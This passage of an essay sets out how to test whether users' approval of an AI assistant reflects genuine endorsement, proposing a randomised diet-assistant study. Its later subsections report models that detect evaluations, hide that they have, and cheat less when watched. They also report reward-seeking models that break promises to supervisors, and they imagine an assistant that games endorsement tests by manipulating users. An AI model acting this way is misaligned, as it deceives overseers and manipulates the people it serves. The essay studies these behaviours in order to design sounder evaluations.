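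Several of the earlier experiments do have a no-AI baseline, but they measured narrower things, such as an opinion after one essay or a score on one quiz. The table shows which of the tests each study bears on. "Time" means the researchers measured people's attitudes or well-being on more than one day.

| Study | Formation | Reflection | Time | Capability | No-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
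| Sharma and colleagues | Yes, from transcripts | Only regret that users volunteered | No, single conversations | Signs of dependence | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, flattery against criticism | No, debriefed but not asked again | No | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, five doses of friendliness | No | Four weeks | Distress at losing access | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Partly, through personal information | Only whether the advice helped | Two to three weeks | No, harmful advice removed | No, control group discussed hobbies |
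| Akbulut and colleagues, on personalisation | Yes, two kinds of personalisation | Regret, before debriefing | Five days | Comfort with human advisers | No |
| Autocomplete experiments in *Science Advances* | Yes, biased suggestions | Warnings and a debriefing | No | No | Yes, people who wrote unaided |
| Wu, on choice blindness | Yes, swapped choices | Explanations of a choice | No | No | No, tested false feedback and not AI influence |
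| Röttger and colleagues | Partly, AI rewriting | A general notice before choosing | No | No | Yes, each writer's own paragraph |
| Shen and Tamkin | No | No | No | Yes, a quiz without AI | Yes, people who learned without AI |

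## How to test for endorsement in an alignment evaluation

Researchers have tried parts of the three tests on AI users, usually one at a time. An evaluator could combine the tests by following the same people from before they use an assistant until after they have spent time without it. For example, to learn whether people who approve of a diet assistant like Alice's really endorse it, the evaluator could recruit 1,500 adults who want to eat better and have never used the assistant.

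### Before anyone uses the assistant

Before anyone uses the assistant, the evaluator asks everyone how much health matters to them compared with pleasure and convenience, and what they want the assistant to do when these conflict. The evaluator also records which ways of changing their minds they would accept, called their preference-change preferences. The assistant can't have shaped these answers, though shame or bad information may have.

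A person or a fixed questionnaire should ask these questions. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (*Full-Stack Alignment*, 2025) point out that when a statement of someone's values comes out of a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell what she would have said unprompted from suggestions she merely accepted.

The evaluator should then wait a few days and ask again, because people's answers vary even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as number of children and time spent waiting. Each session contained 60 choices, and the researchers repeated six cases twice in every session, shuffling the details so that people wouldn't recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up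 to two weeks, answers to a repeated case differed from the person's usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Answers varied least when nearly all the considerations favoured one patient.

At these rates, an evaluator who interviewed people once before and once after they used an assistant would often mistake random variation for the assistant's influence. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 20 per cent of the time, two of her answers will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), even if the assistant has no effect on her.

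People were less consistent on cases they found harder, and slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide, so not all of the variation was carelessness. Some also came to rely on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices can't show whether these people were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. The evaluator therefore has to ask for reasons too, although people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. He should also measure fluctuation on his own questions, since people may be more consistent when choosing their own dinner than when allocating kidneys to strangers.

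### From random assignment to the last interview

The evaluator next divides people at random into three groups of 500. One uses the assistant for three months, another gets advice from human dietitians, and the last gets no help and serves as the no-AI baseline. If the groups' views then differ by more than chance would explain, the kind of help caused the difference. The dietitians' group shows whether any competent adviser would have had a similar effect. But random assignment can't show whether the influence was legitimate. To judge that, the evaluator needs a full log of what the assistant did, including details a transcript would omit, such as which restaurants it listed first.

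The evaluator also has to follow up with people who stop taking part. Of the 1,227 participants who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, only 404 completed three sessions. People who dislike an assistant may be the first to leave a study of it, which would raise the approval rate among those who remain even if nobody came to like it more.

After three months, the evaluator interviews everyone, then shows a randomly chosen half of the assistant's users what the assistant did. Each user in this half sees their own record, with their original request beside the occasions when the assistant went against it, because general warnings have had little effect in earlier experiments. If approval falls in this group, it depended partly on not knowing what the assistant had done. But some people may turn against the assistant because being shown a record feels like being told they were fooled.

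The evaluator should not show the records only to people who moved towards the assistant's view. Some of them will have given an unusual answer that day and would drift back even without seeing the records, so the evaluator would mistake ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the disclosure.

The evaluator then runs a month-long trial like the one that would test for an adaptive preference in Khader's sense. Participants have no assistant, but they can get home-cooked food as easily as burgers and can consult a dietitian. Someone who still chooses burgers may endorse them or may just have a habit that outlasts the month. The dietitian is also a new influence, so the evaluator should randomly assign people to the trial, independently of who sees a record, to separate the effect of the trial from that of seeing the record.

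For the last interview, he hires someone who doesn't work for the developer and doesn't know which group each person was in. The interviewer asks each person whether they would want the same treatment again, would want it for a friend, and are glad to have their current preferences. This can reveal approval that lasted only while the assistant was there to reinforce it, but not a conversion as complete as Bob's. The strongest evidence of endorsement would come from someone whose mind was changed by a method she had accepted in advance, and who still approves after reading the record and living for a month with good alternatives.

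### Two assistants that favour opposite options

The evaluator could also find out how far people's judgements depend on which side an assistant takes. Suppose he builds two versions of it. One favours option A, a strict diet, and the other favours option B, a relaxed one. He gives each version to 500 people at random. Afterwards, 70 per cent of the first group endorse A, compared with 40 per cent of the second. (All the results in this example are invented.)

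Each person has a judgement she would reach with the first version and one she would reach with the second, though only one of these ever happens. There are therefore four kinds of people. Let $f$ be the share who would endorse whatever their version favours, and $c$ the share who would endorse the opposite. People who would reach the same judgement either way cancel out when we subtract one group's result from the other's:

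$$0.70 - 0.40 = f - c.$$

If nobody moves against the steering, $c$ is zero, and the judgement of 30 per cent of people depended on which version they got. But some people may dislike being steered and move against it. Either of the two populations in the table would produce the invented results.

| What a person would endorse | If nobody moves against the steering | If as many as possible do |
|---|---|---|
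| A with either version | 40% | 10% |
| B with either version | 30% | 0% |
| Whatever the version favours | 30% | 60% |
| The opposite of what it favours | 0% | 30% |

In the last column, 90 per cent of judgements depend on the version, so 30 per cent is a minimum. With groups of this size, chance could also shift the measured gap by about six points in either direction.

Even if nobody moves against the steering, the evaluator can't tell from the result which people's judgement depended on it. Of every 70 people in the first group who endorse A, 40 would have done so with either version and 30 would not, but both kinds may give the same answers in an interview. The evaluator can narrow down who was affected by comparing people with similar starting points. If half the participants had firm views on dieting at the start, the gap might be 5 points among them and 55 among the rest. The evaluator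 would then know that people without firm views are easy to steer, but not whether any one of them would have chosen differently with the other version.

Ordinary fluctuation makes the effect look smaller than it is. If people depart from their settled judgement at random with probability $q$, both groups' results move towards 50 per cent, and the measured gap is $(1 - 2q)$ times the real one. If $q$ is 20 per cent, the top of the range in the kidney study, a real gap of 50 points would be measured as 30 points. An evaluator who hadn't measured fluctuation beforehand would underestimate how much the assistant's side matters.

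The gap also doesn't show that either version manipulated anyone, since honest arguments can persuade people too. Measuring how far each version moved opinion requires a group without any AI. If 55 per cent of that group endorse A, each version moved opinion by 15 points. If 68 per cent do, the first version moved it by 2 points and the second by 28. The assistant that the developer plans to release needs its own group, because it may not push as hard as either version.

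Suppose the evaluator tells a random half of each group that their version was built to favour one side, and shows them how. If the gap among these people is only 10 points, either much of the steering depended on their not knowing about it, or they reacted against it once they knew. The group without AI helps to separate these explanations. If endorsement of A in the first group falls from 70 per cent to about 55, people have returned to roughly where they would have been without the AI. If it falls to 40, some probably resent being steered and are rejecting a diet they would otherwise have chosen.

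If the gap stays at 30 points, people may have found reasons they accept as their own, or they may not believe the steering worked on them. The evaluator can learn more by giving each group the other version's best arguments. If the gap then closes, it came from hearing only one side. If it persists, the two diets may suit many people's values about equally well. Each group could then sincerely endorse its diet, but its approval would be poor evidence that its assistant had picked the better one.

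Deliberately steering people's health decisions would be hard to justify, so a real study should use choices that are easy to reverse. Participants should also agree beforehand to the chance of getting a biased assistant. Agreeing puts them on guard, which probably makes the measured effect smaller than in ordinary use. Telling them about the bias afterward may not undo its influence, as in the autocomplete experiments.

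### Applying the tests to four people

Group results can't show whether a particular person's approval is endorsement, but a detailed history sometimes can. Daniel taught himself to love jazz, while Elsa's cult made her love it. The widower tried a financial assistant for a year and then permanently handed over his money, knowing he would forget how to manage it.

| Person | How the approval was formed | Informed reflection | What the person can still do |
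|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Fails if the soothing relied on deceit; on Ammann's account, the assistant is at fault anyway | The earlier Alice objects; the later Alice may not | Passes on the published facts; fails if she has learned to dismiss her doctor |
| Daniel | Passes | Passes, since he was seeking the change | Passes; he could have stopped at any time |
| Elsa | Fails | Uncertain, and she may pass if she judges by the cult's values | Fails while the cult controls her |
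| The widower | Passes | Passes for the version he tried | Passed when he chose; fails later unless someone checks the accounts |

Daniel passes every test, while Elsa might pass if reflection were the only one. The results in the widower's row depend on when the evaluator assesses him. The published example leaves out details about how Alice's assistant soothed her, and no rule for combining the tests can make up for that.

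### When the tests disagree

The most cautious rule is to count approval as endorsement only if it passes all three tests. This protects against a weakness in any one of them. Martin, the dietitian whose assistant exploited his father's death, has every relevant ability but fails the test of how his approval was formed. But the rule also rejects a lot of genuine endorsement. If each test wrongly rejects one genuine case in five, and the errors are independent, only about half of genuine cases pass all three ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The tests can also fail together, which weakens the protection. An assistant that persuades Alice to distrust doctors both makes her reflection less reliable and takes away an adviser.

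An evaluator could instead give each test a score and add them up. This handles borderline cases better, and the widower would do well despite his lost skill. But a high score on one test can then make up for a low score on another. An assistant that manipulates the people who keep using it could still score well overall if its developer made it easy to leave. Martin would score highly on ability, and perhaps on reflection too if he valued honouring his father enough, but neither score changes why he bought the supplements.

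The standard should probably depend on what is at stake and how easily the person could undo the change. If an assistant has influenced someone's taste in music, her approval after a general explanation is probably enough, because she can change a playlist tomorrow if she was wrong to accept it. If it has influenced her decision about surgery, the evaluator should apply all three tests, because a mistake would be more serious and harder to undo.

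I would also require that evaluators never count approval in an AI's favour if the AI won it by deceit or other manipulation, however low the stakes. Lying to someone about a playlist does little damage, but the evaluator still can't learn from her approval whether the assistant served her. A ban on manipulation also stops the developer from trading it off against other things.

This rule needs care when influence builds up over time. One burger is a small matter, but a year of burgers may not be for someone with Alice's health problems, so the evaluator has to judge the whole pattern. He also has to ask whether she is likely to reconsider, not just whether she could. Alice can go back to her diet any day, but if the assistant has taken away her interest in doing so, the change is harder to reverse than it seems. For both reasons, her case calls for the full set of tests. The widower's case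 does too, because he has handed over all his money.

If Alice's approval fails the tests, the developer can still look for other evidence that the assistant served her well, such as her blood test results.

### What could make the results misleading

A comparison group without AI may be hard to find. People whom the evaluator tells to manage without AI may use another chatbot anyway. If 40 per cent of them get much the same influence that way, a 20-point effect will look like 12 points. Their starting values may also reflect assistants they used years before. The study can still measure what this particular assistant added, which is what its developer needs to know, but not what people would have valued in a world without AI. It would also miss a change that every assistant encourages, because that change would appear in both groups.

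#### Assistants that recognise a study

An assistant may also behave better in the study than in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

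A model may wonder whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same way whether or not one expects to be tested. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit conversations, but cheema objects that the company says little about how those choices changed. One example comes from a small and very tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, in which peralice (2026) gave a related model a task on which it tended to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark.

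A diet assistant that behaved this way might closely follow the requests of people who mention a study and soothe everyone else. The evaluator can't rely on the assistant to reveal that it has detected a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy think tank, describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

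A study with real people and real dinners gives the assistant fewer clues that it is being tested than an artificial test would, so there is good reason to run it inside the ordinary product with users who have agreed to take part. The evaluator can also plant clues at random, for instance by having some participants mention an interview with researchers, and check whether the assistant treats those participants differently. If it doesn't, that is some reassurance, though the assistant may have detected the study from other signs present in every conversation.

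#### Approval trained to pass

Training could also produce an assistant that aims to do well on the test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether models learn to pursue whatever is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. This is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a model that pursues its grader's rewards and one that does what its developers intend will act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

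Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across a wider set of coding tasks, later versions also tended more to do what the grader rewards rather than what leadership prefers.

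This result bears on what happens if developers reward assistants for passing tests of endorsement, although nobody in this work tried to influence a user, and a released model would also have had safety training. An assistant trained on the design above might learn to use only the methods each person had approved, but choose among them purely for their effect on the last interview. It might tell users early on that researchers will one day show them an alarming record, and that sensible people don't overreact to such things. It might keep offering every alternative but make them all sound tiresome. The resulting approval could last through disclosure and a month away from the assistant, even though the AI had produced it.

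Keeping the tests out of training and changing their details often helps, but less so if a model can guess what evaluators want. The evaluator could also use Højmark and colleagues' method and train one copy of the diet assistant to believe that graders reward lasting approval, and another to believe that they reward following users' instructions. As with the pair of assistants that favour opposite diets, only one thing differs between the copies, in this case what the model believes rather than what the user hears. If the two copies treated people like Alice very differently, good results in the main study would be weak evidence about how the assistant behaves when it expects no grader. A small difference wouldn't rule out this problem, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise tests of this sort and play along.

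### Judging the assistant by its role

Because approval is hard to interpret, an evaluator might prefer to judge what the assistant did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet standards appropriate to their social role, negotiated by the people they affect. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what users want and helps them make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It lets users' values change through exploration and reflection without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests. They add that developers already partly work this way, since paid raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

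This handles Alice's case rather well. A good assistant could have asked her openly whether she still wanted it to refuse burgers, but it would not have quietly dropped her request because she seemed happier that way. We can judge this without deciding whether the earlier or the later Alice has more authority, and her contentment can't change that judgment. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self counts. Most of us judge a doctor partly by whether she told the truth and respected her patient's decisions, even when the patient is delighted with her.

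Evaluators still need the tests if they adopt role-based standards. To find out whether an assistant manipulated someone, they have to investigate how that person's attitude formed. Standards for conduct also don't settle whether the conduct benefited the person, and approval that has passed the tests is useful evidence that it did. Evaluators could therefore use the agreed standards to decide what an assistant may do to win approval, and the tests to decide how much weight to give that approval.

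The proposal also depends on agreement, and people can adapt what they agree to as well as what they want. In the user studies, people who spent weeks with a friendlier AI wanted more AI companionship, and five days of conversations made people more accepting of others who seek friendship from chatbots. If a company asked its long-standing users whether a good assistant should comfort people worried about their health, their answers might reflect what they had come to expect from using its assistant.

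Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer partial answers. One is to use the standards that people *would* agree on, but someone then has to specify the conditions of this hypothetical agreement, which raises the same difficulties as idealised reflection. They also consider what makes an agreement fair. On one account, it is enough that everyone gains relative to a fair starting point. This is easy to satisfy if we neglect the starting point, since Jayamma gained from her job at the kiln compared with having no job. They lean towards a more demanding account, on which standards must rest on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This account resists adaptation better because it concerns a person's reasons rather than her present attitude. Jayamma had good grounds to reject unequal pay even though she accepted it. But somebody still has to judge which objections are reasonable, and an assistant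 could influence the judges.

Edelman and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, describe one attempt to reach such agreement. A language model interviewed a representative sample of Americans about what an assistant should pay attention to in difficult conversations, such as one with a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. Afterwards, 89 per cent agreed that both the process and its outcome were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. That level of acceptance is encouraging on a divisive subject, but because an AI did the interviewing, it needs the same scrutiny as Alice's approval of her assistant. Edelman and colleagues list telling genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open problem.

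To test whether people's support for a standard depends on their exposure to it, an evaluator could randomly assign them a flattering or a plain-spoken assistant, then ask both groups some weeks later whether assistants should be allowed to flatter. If the flattered group were 30 percentage points more likely to say yes, much of the support for flattery would depend on having experienced it. A standard that both groups accept would be safer to rely on. If every assistant on the market flattered its users, though, the evaluator would learn nothing from comparing their users. He would then need people who use no assistant, or could start from rules older than AI, such as requiring advisers to say who is paying them.
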